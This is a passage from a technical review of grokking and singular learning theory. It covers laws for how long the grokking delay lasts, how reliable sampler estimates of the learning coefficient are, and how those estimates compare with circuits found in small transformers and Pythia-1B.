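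Their experiments also suggest that the number of examples a network needs grows roughly as p^(5/3), which is a factor of about 3.5 from p = 53 to p = 113. The break-even point in λ should grow only in proportion to p, a factor of 2.1. The two quantities are not quite the same, because a network may need more examples to find the rule than are needed to make the rule preferable. In ungrokking, the network starts with the rule, so measuring the ungrokking threshold at several values of p would be a more direct test.

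The lazy account is also consistent with the fixed features that Cullen and colleagues assumed when they derived λ for the memorising solution. Output weights can be fitted quickly to fixed features, which explains without using λ why the memorising solution can come first even if the generalising solution has a lower λ.

### A Bayesian transition in the same network

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, studied modular addition in a network with squaring neurons, like the one Cullen and colleagues used later. They calculated the posterior over a neuron's weights in the limit of a very large network and large p. The central quantity is the strength of a wave at a given frequency in the neuron's input weights.

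At first, the most probable wave strength is zero, and the neuron's weights fluctuate randomly around it. As the amount of data grows or the noise shrinks, a second peak appears in the posterior at a strength well above zero. In the mixed phase that follows, the two peaks are about equally probable, so some neurons contain a clear wave and others do not. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in a vapour, a first-order transition in physics. Eventually, only neurons with waves remain probable. For p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixed phase began when the noise variance fell to 0.227 and ended at 0.175, and the test error dropped by 30 per cent between those two points.

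This theory explains more than a comparison of two values of λ does, because it predicts where the transition happens and what the neurons look like on either side. The transition is still Bayesian and depends on sample size, noise and width. Rubin and colleagues trained their networks to equilibrium, so the number of training steps does not appear in the theory. Their calculation for modular addition also replaced the training set with the whole addition table, which removes the gap between training and test error. It added an unusual penalty on large weights to keep the mathematics manageable.

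Not everyone who describes grokking as a phase transition finds a first-order one. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved several very simple models exactly and found a second-order transition, in which the test error falls continuously to zero. In the simplest, the only parameter is a threshold that separates two groups of points with a gap between them. Training moves the threshold towards a resting point, more and more slowly as it gets closer. The training error reaches zero when the threshold passes the last training example on the wrong side, and the test error reaches zero when it enters the gap. With no regularisation, the delay in units of training time is

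log(d₁/d₂),

where d₁ is the threshold's distance from its resting point at the first event and d₂ its distance at the second. If d₁ is 0.5 and d₂ is 0.005, the delay is about 4.6, compared with 0.7 if d₂ is 0.25. A long delay can therefore arise even when there is only one solution and nothing that resembles a memorised table.

### Delays in other simple models

Grokking also occurs outside deep networks. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier reports of it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no neurons. If the delay has one general cause, it cannot be specific to transformers or to the clock algorithm.

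*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model with one useful input and many inputs that are random noise. The useful input always indicates the right label but is very weak, with a strength ε of perhaps 0.01. The model multiplies this input by a product of two parameters, uv, and has an ordinary weight for each noise input. Training quickly adjusts the noise weights to fit the training labels. The product uv grows much more slowly, in a time proportional to 1/ε, so a signal ten times weaker makes the delay about ten times longer. The delay occurs even without weight decay. Too much weight decay prevents generalisation, because it shrinks u and v faster than the weak signal can increase them.

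The example also shows how accuracy alone can be misleading. One experiment used 400 training examples and 360 noise inputs. By a standard result for linear regression, fitting the noise removes about 90 per cent of the squared error, enough to classify nearly every training example correctly. The other 10 per cent remains until the model learns the useful input. The generalising solution therefore has a lower training loss, and training would move towards it even without a preference for simplicity. The SLT argument about grokking assumes that the two solutions have nearly equal loss, so researchers should check the loss as well as the accuracy before applying it.

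*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds the SLT penalty directly into a model without neurons. This model, the Singular Feature Machine, has p² weights, one for each pairing of a frequency from the first input with a frequency from the second. Each step corrects the weights using the errors, then deletes any weight below a threshold derived from a penalty proportional to log n for each nonzero weight. Addition needs only the p weights whose two frequencies match. As the model deletes the others, an approximate λ falls from p²/2 to p/2, or from about 4,700 to 49 for p = 97, and the model begins to generalise.

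Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about neural networks and say that it proves nothing about stochastic gradient descent. Their explanation of the delay also has a flaw. They assume that memorising fits the data exactly and has a penalty of about p² log n. The rule's penalty is only p log n, plus a term proportional to n because it leaves a small error. They conclude that memorising is preferred when n is small and the rule when n is large. But n grows faster than log n, so their formula gives the opposite order. The rule could still become preferred later if its error shrank during training, but then the optimiser would determine the timing. They also let n increase with the number of training steps, which they call heuristic and Cullen and colleagues explicitly avoid.

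### Predicting the length of the delay

The most successful predictions of the delay so far use weight norm. After a network has memorised its data, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion at each step unless the gradient opposes it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats the delay as the time this shrinkage takes to bring the norm from its memorising value to its generalising value. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the weights would shrink by 0.1 per cent per step, and halving the norm would take about 690 steps. The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to the learning rate and to the weight decay, and grow with the logarithm of the ratio between the two norms. All three relations held well in 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and a third task.

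*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tested a similar law on new runs. After fitting two constants to one combination of settings, it predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 18 per cent, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Delays differed by about 20 per cent even between runs with identical settings, so the predictions could hardly have been more accurate.

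The exact form of the law is less certain. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay to the power 0.64 and to the square root of the learning rate. Doubling the weight decay would then shorten the time by about 36 per cent instead of halving it. Part of the difference may come from measuring the time from the start of training instead of from the end of memorisation.

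*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal relation between weight norm and delay as unclear. Two later studies intervened on the norm, and their results seem to conflict. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, none of six networks grokked when the experimenters froze the norm or the weight decay after memorisation, while all three control networks did. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, networks held at a fixed norm grokked whatever its value, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm.

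The exponential law can reconcile them. For the simpler of the two architectures in that study, the delay was proportional to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at the point of generalisation. Holding the norm at 1.5 times its usual value makes the delay about 40 times longer than holding it at the usual value. Holding it at twice the usual value makes the delay 1,800 times longer, so in most experiments the network would appear never to grok.

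The law also shows that a network can generalise without its norm falling. This is compatible with circuit efficiency, because training can still lower the loss at a fixed norm by shifting more of that norm to the more efficient circuit.

These laws assume that the network memorises first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) examines when it does, by fitting separate formulas to the time a network needs to memorise and the time it needs to generalise. Memorisation time grows exponentially with the share of the network's storage capacity that the training data would fill. Generalisation time rises with p and falls with the number of parameters. Grokking begins at the network size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. The study tested several possible mechanisms behind the formulas, but none fully reproduced how generalisation time depends on p and network size.

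### Is regularisation enough?

Results like these support an objection to using SLT here at all. In the online discussion of the DevInterp result, one participant suspected that a simple argument about regularisation was enough to explain how training proceeds during grokking, and that SLT would add nothing beyond simpler arguments. The participant admitted to not having thought about it enough, but later evidence about timing mostly supports this view. Researchers can predict delays from the norm, the learning rate and the weight decay, and no one has done so from λ.

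The free energy formula itself suggests why the norm matters so much. SLT assumes a fixed prior, under which the norm affects only the constant term. In ordinary training, however, weight decay of strength c acts roughly like adding c/2 times the squared norm to the average loss. Multiplying this by n, as in the free energy, gives

n · loss + (nc/2) · squared norm.

The penalty for a large norm now grows with n, faster than the penalty for a large λ, which grows with log n. With 4,000 examples and c = 0.001, a difference of 100 in squared norm changes the total penalty by 200, and a difference of 10 in λ changes it by 83.

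SLT researchers can reply that this kind of regularisation does not explain the run in which the norm rose without weight decay, or runs in which other penalties produced grokking. Supporters of the regularisation argument then have to choose a different norm for each case, such as the Euclidean norm or the largest weight. The theoretical λ has the same definition in every case and does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the network. This would be an advantage if λ fell in every case, but researchers have mostly measured it in runs where the norm also falls.

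The runs with a fixed norm can test whether the fall in the estimated λ is a side effect of shrinking weights. If λ still fell shortly before generalisation in these runs, shrinking weights could not be the cause. If it stayed flat while the network generalised, the regularisation argument would be much stronger.

### Barriers between solutions

Lakkapragada's test, described earlier, is the most direct attempt to predict the delay from SLT. He found a weak relation, based only on the 168 of his 500 addition networks that grokked. Some of the other 332 might have grokked with more training, so the sample probably lacks the longest delays, which can make a real relation look weaker. He also recorded each run at only 100 points, which limited how precisely he could time the transition.

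The more basic problem is that he compared the free energies of the two end points, but the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between them. In a neural network, the barrier need not be a rise in the loss. A narrow passage also acts as a barrier, because a random walk rarely finds it. Measuring this kind of barrier would require the volume of good parameters along the route, whereas λ describes only the neighbourhood of each end point.

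A barrier also seems unlikely to cause the delay in ordinary grokking runs. If a network had to wait for a rare random push to cross one, its chance of escaping would be about the same at every step. The delays of identical runs would then vary widely, with a standard deviation about as large as their average. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* reports a much smaller variation, about 20 per cent, which better fits a steady drift such as the one towards smaller weights that Boursier and colleagues describe. The run of Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which has no random pushes. Barriers may matter more near the critical dataset size, where some of the networks of Varma and colleagues spent millions of epochs on one or more plateaus.

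The superposition model seems better suited to a search for barriers, since its runs pause at distinct polygons. Lakkapragada trained 60 of these models for 4,500 steps each and counted a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by at least a tenth of its total drop. The times between transitions fell into three clusters, though he thinks the clustering may be partly a product of this method. With so few distinct times, a small change in what counts as a transition can greatly alter the fitted line, and its slope changed sign when he used a simpler method.

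The difference in free energy also does not show which features are guessed and which are silent, though this largely determined where the runs of Chen and colleagues could go. Two polygons can differ greatly in free energy and still have no easy route between them. Predicting how long a run will stay at a polygon would require knowing which of the polygon's features are silent.

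## How reliable the estimated learning coefficient is

Nearly every learning coefficient reported for a trained network is an estimate from a random walk. For the two toy networks, researchers know exact values only for a few polygons in the superposition model and for some idealised versions of the modular-addition network. The estimate equals the theoretical λ only in a limit that no experiment reaches. It has been wrong on both toy networks, and these errors affect some conclusions much more than others.

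### What the random walk measures

The estimate is the average excess loss along the walk multiplied by τ, which is usually n/log n for n data points. τ is an inverse temperature, so a higher τ keeps the walk at lower loss. Watanabe proved that the estimate is correct on average as n goes to infinity. His theorem assumes that the starting point has the lowest loss in a bounded neighbourhood and that the walk samples from the posterior on that neighbourhood. In practice, researchers replace the boundary with a soft pull towards the starting point. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't cover their own experiments.

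For a parabolic valley, we can calculate what a perfect sampler would return at a finite temperature. If the loss rises as ½μu² along a direction with curvature μ, the estimate is

½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ),

where the sum runs over all directions and r is the typical distance that the pull would allow on flat ground. Ji and colleagues use this formula to separate the effect of curvature from everything else the sampler registers.

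A valley with one steep direction (μ = 1) and one shallow direction (μ = 0.001) has λ = 1. With 1,000 samples, τ is about 145. If r = 1, the steep direction then contributes 0.497 and the shallow one only 0.063, for an estimate of 0.56. A million samples would raise the estimate to 0.99. Loosening the pull to r = 10 with 1,000 samples would raise the shallow direction's share to 0.47, but it would also make it easier for the walk to move to another solution.

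The estimate is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above 1/(τr²). If a network has a clear gap between steep and flat directions, this count hardly depends on τ or r. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in the components of a language model, where the count kept growing as they raised τ. When all the curvatures are far below the threshold, the estimate is approximately ½τr² times their sum, which is the Hessian trace. This may be why the estimate followed the trace during much of grokking.

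The estimate is also too low where two valleys cross, as in the loss u²v², the earlier model of two interchangeable circuits. Its λ is 1/2. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derived a formula for what a perfect sampler would return, which gives 0.36 for about 1,120 samples and r = 1. Halving the shortfall would take about 3.5 million samples. A single circuit with loss u² has the same λ, but its estimate would be almost exactly 0.5 at the smaller sample size.

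### Checks against known answers

For Lakkapragada's linear networks, the fitted curve is 11 to 13 per cent below the theoretical λ at every middle-layer width, if we ignore any constant term. With 50 neurons in that layer, for example, it gives about 3,295 instead of 3,750. The estimates therefore preserve the order of the networks and nearly preserve the ratios between their λ values.

In a second, less successful check, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points, with inputs from −1 to 1 or from a narrower interval. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so λ should be (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this and fell further as the interval narrowed. His explanation is that different polynomials can agree on a limited interval, which would make the model singular.

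That explanation cannot be right, because two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, and an interval contains infinitely many. The one real source of degeneracy is that 500 data points cannot determine more than 500 coefficients, so the training loss has exactly flat directions from degree 500 upwards. At lower degrees, the likelier cause is directions that are nearly flat.

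For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by less than one millionth. With the usual temperature for 500 samples and r = 1, this coefficient alone would contribute about two trillionths to the estimate, compared with 0.40 on the full interval. Even on the full interval, x²⁰ and x²² have similar values, so raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount has little effect on the output. This direction contributes only 0.004 to the estimate.

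One could test this by rewriting the polynomials as sums of Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated over the interval, scaled to equal size. This would remove the nearly flat directions without changing λ. If the estimates then rose to about (d + 1)/2 at degrees well below 500, near-flatness would be the cause. The example also shows that the estimate, unlike λ, depends on the coordinates used to write the model.

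Hitchcock and Hoogland built a more demanding benchmark from deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates for such networks with the lowest λ of any solution, which is only a lower bound for the solution being measured. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed solutions whose λ they could calculate exactly, and tested five samplers on them. Plain SGLD, the method used on the superposition model, was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. Larger steps did not help much there, and caused more runs to break down numerically.

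Samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter worked across a wider range of settings and more often ranked large networks correctly. One of them, RMSProp-SGLD, also failed obviously when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. However, the adaptive samplers gave values that were consistently too high at typical solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain.

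No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers works here. The existing proofs for SGLD assume, roughly, that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with the weights. Linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. Both toy networks do too, because the loss grows as the fourth power of the weights in the superposition model and as the sixth power in a network with squaring neurons.

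Known answers can still help researchers choose settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed down the step size, temperature and pull by finding where the estimates for a deep linear network matched its true λ. Settings that suit a linear network may not suit another type, so it would be better to use a test network more like the one being studied. For modular addition, one could give a squaring network random weights and use its own outputs as the targets. The formula of Cullen and colleagues, K(3p − 1)/2, would then give the true λ, which is 7,900 for p = 53 and K = 100 neurons.

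### Negative values and the 4-gons

Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at the most degenerate polygons when the random walk moved to a polygon with a lower loss. They used the same sampler settings for all 400 training runs because they could not know in advance which polygon a run would visit.

Suppose a walk starts at the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon but spends all its time around the 4⁺-gon, where the loss is 0.0486 lower. With 1,000 samples, this drop subtracts 7.0 from the estimate. The 4⁺-gon's own coefficient adds about 5.8, so the estimate is −1.2 instead of 4.1.

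Chen and colleagues trusted only the ranking of these estimates, which they found to be correct. But the polygons with the highest loss have the lowest estimated λ, and a walk that escapes from one of them can also have the largest drop in loss. Escaping walks could therefore produce the expected ranking even if the estimates don't measure degeneracy.

For their reference values, Chen and colleagues took more care. They used 5,000 samples and ran ten walks of 10,000 steps from each polygon. They discarded any walk that had a loss below the starting value in more than 5 per cent of its samples. The results for the three polygons with known coefficients were all too high:

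| Polygon | Estimated λ | Standard deviation | Theoretical λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 5⁺ | 9.9 | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 8.5 |

The value for the 5⁺-gon is above 9, the maximum for a model with 18 parameters. Discarding the walks that fell may be part of the reason, since it removes the lowest estimates.

They also chose the step size by hand for each group of polygons. It was a hundred times smaller at the most degenerate polygons than at the 5-gon and 6-gon, with the same number of steps. Where the loss is flat, a random walk with the smaller step size covers only a tenth of the distance. It may not have time to spread along the shallower directions, which would further lower the estimate at the polygons that already rank lowest.

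SLT's theorems assume that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The loss is not analytic at a 4-gon, which is why Chen and colleagues got several values of λ for the four-feature model, from 4 to 5.5.

Defining λ by volume still gives a single value, although they do not make this calculation. An error in a corner's length or bias raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. The four angles add up to 360 degrees, so widening one pushes another below 90 degrees, and the resulting leakage also raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change. Only rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so 11 of the 12 parameters count, and λ = 11/2 = 5.5. The lower values come from counting some directions as flat when they are flat only over a distance that shrinks to zero as the allowed excess loss does.

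With six features, the same argument gives a λ of 7.5 for the 4-gon, but the estimate was 5.3. Rotation and the biases of the two silent features are free, which leaves 15 directions. The vectors of the silent features are not free because the corners of the square have zero bias, so even a short vector leaks into the output of at least one corner. At the 5-gon, the negative biases of the corners block this leakage, and λ is 7. The 4-gon is therefore more complex than the 5-gon by the volume definition, but its estimate is lower.

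This matters for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis because training reached the 5-gon from the 4⁺-gon, whose corners also have zero bias. If the estimate of 5.8 for the 4⁺-gon is too low for the same reason and the true value is above 7, that step lowered both the loss and λ, which would count against the hypothesis. But λ describes only very small excess losses, so an estimate below the true value could still be a better guide to the posterior at a few hundred samples.

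### Estimates in the middle of training

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that the estimate makes sense as an approximation to λ near any local minimum. In the middle of training, the network is usually on a slope instead, and the walk drifts downhill until the pull stops it. On a perfectly straight slope of steepness g, Cai shows that the estimate is

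−τ²r²g².

With τ = 145 and g = 0.1, this is −210 for r = 1 and −2.1 for r = 0.1.

A tighter pull reduces both the error and the contribution of curvature by the same factor. For a very tight pull, the estimate is about r² times (½τ · trace − τ²g²), where the trace is the sum of the curvatures. The estimate is then positive only if the trace is greater than 2τg², and tightening the pull further doesn't change this condition. This may partly explain why Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable curves with a strong pull, but an estimate made this way is closer to a measure of curvature and slope than to a count of directions.

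Cai measured the size of the problem in five networks trained on handwritten digits. After one epoch, the usual estimate averaged −3,161, and it stayed negative until about the ninth epoch. Using the lowest loss along the walk as the reference, instead of the loss at its start, gave 235, and using the fully trained network's loss gave 4,322.

Cai's alternative builds on a 2019 method by Toru Imai. In the limit, the excess loss multiplied by τ has a mean and a variance that both equal λ. The variance does not depend on a reference loss, so one can use it anywhere. However, it includes noise from computing the loss on small batches. Cai measures this noise by repeating the calculation at the same parameters, then subtracts it. At epoch 40, the noise made up 77.5 per cent of the variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the curve fell without the correction but rose in all five networks with it.

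The corrected variance still includes the slope, which now adds τ²r²g² instead of subtracting it. When Cai also removed the variation due to the slope, the late rise was no longer consistent. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic at a chosen scale and does not equate it with λ.

The hackathon team restricted the walk to directions perpendicular to the starting gradient, which removes the error completely on a straight slope. On a curved surface, the starting point becomes a critical point within the allowed directions, but it may be a saddle, so the walk can still move downhill. The team found these estimates more sensitive to the sampler settings than those at minima, and considered them an ad hoc extension with no exact theoretical value.

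### Which findings depend on exact values

Chen and colleagues used theoretical coefficients to predict the posterior's switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, so that prediction does not depend on the sampler for λ. The estimates also put these two polygons in the correct order. The order of the 4-gons relative to the 5-gon and the reported rises in λ for transitions between 4-gons are much less certain.

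The scaling with p in modular addition is fairly robust. A constant percentage error would not change whether the estimate grows linearly or quadratically, and in the linear networks the error was nearly constant. Sampling errors alone could explain the contrast between networks trained on the rule and those trained on random tables only if the errors grew with p in one kind of network and not the other. The polynomial results show that errors can vary in this way when many directions are nearly flat, so the comparison is worth repeating at several temperatures.

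Repeating the estimates at several temperatures would also help interpret the decline during grokking. Doubling τ should change the estimate little if it mainly counts directions, but should nearly double it if it mainly adds up shallow curvatures. The decline could be real in either case, but it would be good evidence that the network had fewer constrained directions only in the first case.

Other findings need more precision than the method has shown. The estimates for the hackathon networks with four to seven circuits were within 10 per cent of one another, close enough to rule out growth in proportion to the number of circuits, which would be 75 per cent. But they do not show that λ is exactly independent of that number, because the estimates for the known polygons were off by 6 to 17 per cent. The factor of two between the measured slope of 8p and the predicted 4p could reflect extra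 circuits, as the team suggested, or the sampler settings. The training-set size at which the rule becomes simpler than a memorised table, about 15 per cent of the table for p = 53, is therefore uncertain too. It would halve if the true slope were 4p and the estimate for memorised examples were correct.

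## Direct comparisons of circuits and learning coefficients in language models

The studies that estimated λ during grokking did not track the circuit's formation in the same runs. Researchers have compared λ with circuit formation in transformers trained on text. Nobody knows the features of a language in advance or can derive an exact λ for a language model, so the language-model studies compare estimates of λ with the results of ablations and other interventions.

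### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025; first version 2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the Pile, a large public collection. The transformer had about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

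Earlier researchers had found that networks of this design contain an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Mr Darcy" and the current token is "Mr", the circuit predicts "Darcy". A previous-token head in the first layer records, at each position, which token came just before. An induction head in the second layer uses these records to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

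Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into stages using only λ. They smoothed its curve and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams (which token tends to follow which) |
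| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |

Some of the timings match closely. The network's predictions were most similar to simple bigram statistics around step 900, which is also the first stage boundary identified from λ. The induction circuit's development matches the stages less closely. The heads that later form the circuit began to share directions for passing information during LM2, before the circuit was detectable in their attention patterns or the network's outputs. The previous-token heads then strengthened throughout LM3 and LM4.

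Networks change in many ways during any long stretch of training, so finding some change in four of five stages is not strong evidence by itself. Hoogland and colleagues also knew from earlier work which circuit to look for. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages, which strengthens the evidence.

The estimated λ rose by 48.9 while the network learned bigrams and other common sequences, but by only 7.1 overall while the induction circuit formed. By this measure, a store of common sequences is much more complex than a rule for continuing repeated ones, just as a memorised table is more complex than the rule for modular addition.

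The run also gives a rough test of the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which Chen and colleagues proposed for the superposition model. Loss and λ both fell during LM3, which counts against the hypothesis. The drop in λ is small enough to be estimation error, but λ also fell by 12.3 and then 44.1 in two stages of the regression transformer while its loss was falling.

If stages follow the Bayesian order, each should also lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The loss falls by 0.088 per unit of λ in LM1, 0.054 in LM2 and 0.046 in LM4, but by 0.19 in LM5. LM5 therefore breaks the pattern, though it may not be a transition, since it has no known change in structure.

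### A coefficient for each attention head

One λ for the whole network cannot show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated λ for each of the 16 heads in the same network. For each estimate, they let the random walk change only one head's weights and froze all the others. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of text to see how much of the head's structure mattered for that text.

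Separately, they sorted the heads by behaviour into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and the rest, which they called multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with other tokens in between. Removing a multigram head mostly harms the prediction of such sequences.

When an algorithm grouped the heads by how their λ changed during training, the groups matched these types, so heads that did similar things had also developed in similar ways. Wang and colleagues could not group the heads confidently from their final λ values alone.

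In the second layer, heads with a higher λ tended to memorise more multigrams, while those with a lower λ followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching. This result, from one small network, supports Lau and colleagues' suspicion that real networks do not behave like their lookup-table example.

The two induction heads had almost the same estimated λ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher λ on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and examined which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher λ, these more often involved punctuation and special characters.

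Wang and colleagues also used λ to find a new circuit. They suspected that two-layer networks first learn simple multigrams separately in each layer, then replace some of them with longer ones that need both layers. To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams, and used data it generated to measure λ for each head in the two-layer network. From LM3 onwards, these values fell relative to the same heads' λ on ordinary text.

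The fall was easy to explain for the previous-token and induction heads, because they were taking on other roles, but it was surprising for the first-layer multigram heads, which seemed to keep the same role throughout. Ablation showed that one of these multigram heads had switched to different multigrams. At step 8,500 it was responsible for one set of multigrams, but by the end of training removing it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, as did removing a particular second-layer head.

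Wang and colleagues used path patching to check whether the first-layer heads were now passing information to that second-layer head. This method replaces the output of some components only where one later component reads it. When they removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to the bracket head, the loss rose on nested brackets, but the effect on brackets without nesting was small by the end of training. The weights also indicated that, from LM4 onwards, the second-layer multigram heads read more from the first-layer ones.

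In this case, λ showed where to look and roughly when something had changed, but it did not identify the change, since the same fall in λ had a different explanation in the induction heads. The evidence for the circuit comes from the interventions and the weights.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues wanted a comparison that did not use λ to find the circuit. They used Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters whose developers saved 154 checkpoints during training. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons, called an MLP, for a total of 144 components. The task was to close nested brackets of up to four types. For example, after "( [ ]" the correct closing bracket is ")".

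Pythia-1B does this only moderately well. It gave the right closing bracket as its most likely next token 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal at that point too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

Ji and colleagues used ablations, probes and path patching to identify 26 components that work in five steps. The components encode the brackets, update a record of which ones are open, read the type of bracket needed, convert it to a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. Removing the part of the activations that holds the record of open brackets reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 60 per cent.

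They then measured the geometry of the loss for every component at every checkpoint. They replaced the usual loss with the divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions after a parameter change. Each checkpoint is exactly at a minimum of this divergence, which avoids the problem of estimating λ on a slope. But the estimates describe how tightly the parameters fix the network's current predictions, including the wrong ones.

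They also kept the parameter changes small enough that the predictions barely changed. The usual random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the network's behavior.

At the final checkpoint, components with a higher estimated λ tended to have larger effects when ablated (rank correlation 0.64). On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for such text, so the lower correlation does not rule out a link there, but they have so far shown one only on artificial strings.

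Their main result is that changes in a component's ablation effect from one training checkpoint to the next tended to correlate positively with changes in its Fisher trace. The Fisher trace is the Hessian trace of the divergence they used as the loss, not λ. After they accounted for the network's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step, the median rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of the components.

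Much of this agreement was a trend shared across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced a component's own ablation effects with the median effects of all components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the effects of a randomly chosen component instead, it was 0.26. The correlation for circuit components was 0.56, only slightly higher than the 0.49 for all the others. The Fisher trace therefore indicates fairly well whether components in general are becoming more or less important, but it is a poor way to find the ones that form the circuit.

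A component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network as well as on the component's own weights. When Ji and colleagues divided each change in the trace among its causes, the component's own weights accounted for about a fifth, and earlier and later parts of the network accounted for the rest.

They also estimated how many directions in each component's parameters the predictions constrain, which is closer to what λ measures. Changes in this count were more specific to each component, correlating at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effects and at 0.13 with the median effects. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own ablation effects was only 0.09.

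Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that the predictions already constrain. An ablation would detect this growth, but λ does not change when the loss becomes steeper along such a direction. Even a perfect estimate of λ can therefore stay the same while a circuit strengthens.

Another measure, the curvature of the loss as a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down, had a correlation of 0.97 with the ablation effects. Since ablation reduces that output to zero, this result mostly shows that the effect of a small reduction predicts the effect of a complete one. The measure involves only one direction in parameter space, whereas λ depends on all of them.

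Both methods underestimate redundant components when these are examined one at a time. Removing all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, presumably because the other heads can compensate when one is missing. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the single-ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of the joint ablation (0.03).

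### One map from parameters to predictions

Ji and colleagues also argue that circuit researchers and SLT researchers study the same mathematical object, the map from a component's parameters to the network's predictions on a fixed set of inputs. Circuit researchers want to know how the component helps produce those predictions, while SLT researchers want to know which parameter changes preserve them.

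These questions are linked because every change to a component's parameters is exactly equivalent to an intervention on its activations. Suppose we change the parameters slightly, then restore the original ones but insert by hand the output that the changed parameters produced. The network makes the same predictions as it did with the changed parameters, so the same divergence measures the effect of both changes on the predictions.

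The map also determines λ. Small changes to the parameters may affect the predictions in only a few independent ways. If the number of these ways, ρ, stays constant near the trained parameters, then λ = ρ/2. For the earlier example (u + v)², ρ = 1 and λ = 1/2.

This argument is a strong reply to the objection that the two accounts have no common measure, because it gives them one by construction. A circuit also limits which learning coefficients are possible, because a component whose parameters affect the predictions in more independent ways has a higher λ.

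However, a shared measure does not let us derive one account from the other. ρ counts the constraints on a component but does not show their purpose, so different circuits can have the same λ, as some polygons do in the superposition model. The equivalence also holds in only one direction, because researchers can insert outputs that no change to the component's parameters could produce.

The formula λ = ρ/2 also does not cover some of the cases that most interest SLT researchers. In the model of two interchangeable circuits, the loss is u²v² and the output depends on uv. When both circuits are intact, u and v are zero, and a small change to either parameter alone has no effect. Once one of them is nonzero, changing the other has an effect. ρ therefore jumps from 0 to 1, so the formula does not apply, although λ is still 1/2. Where the formula does apply, λ is half the number of directions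 in which the loss curves, and SLT adds little to an ordinary analysis of curvature.

### Using λ to choose an algorithm

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used λ to influence what a network learns. They call their method the dual of interpretability because it starts from a desired structure and works out which training data would produce it. Its main tool is the susceptibility, which measures how giving more weight to a training example would change a quantity such as λ.

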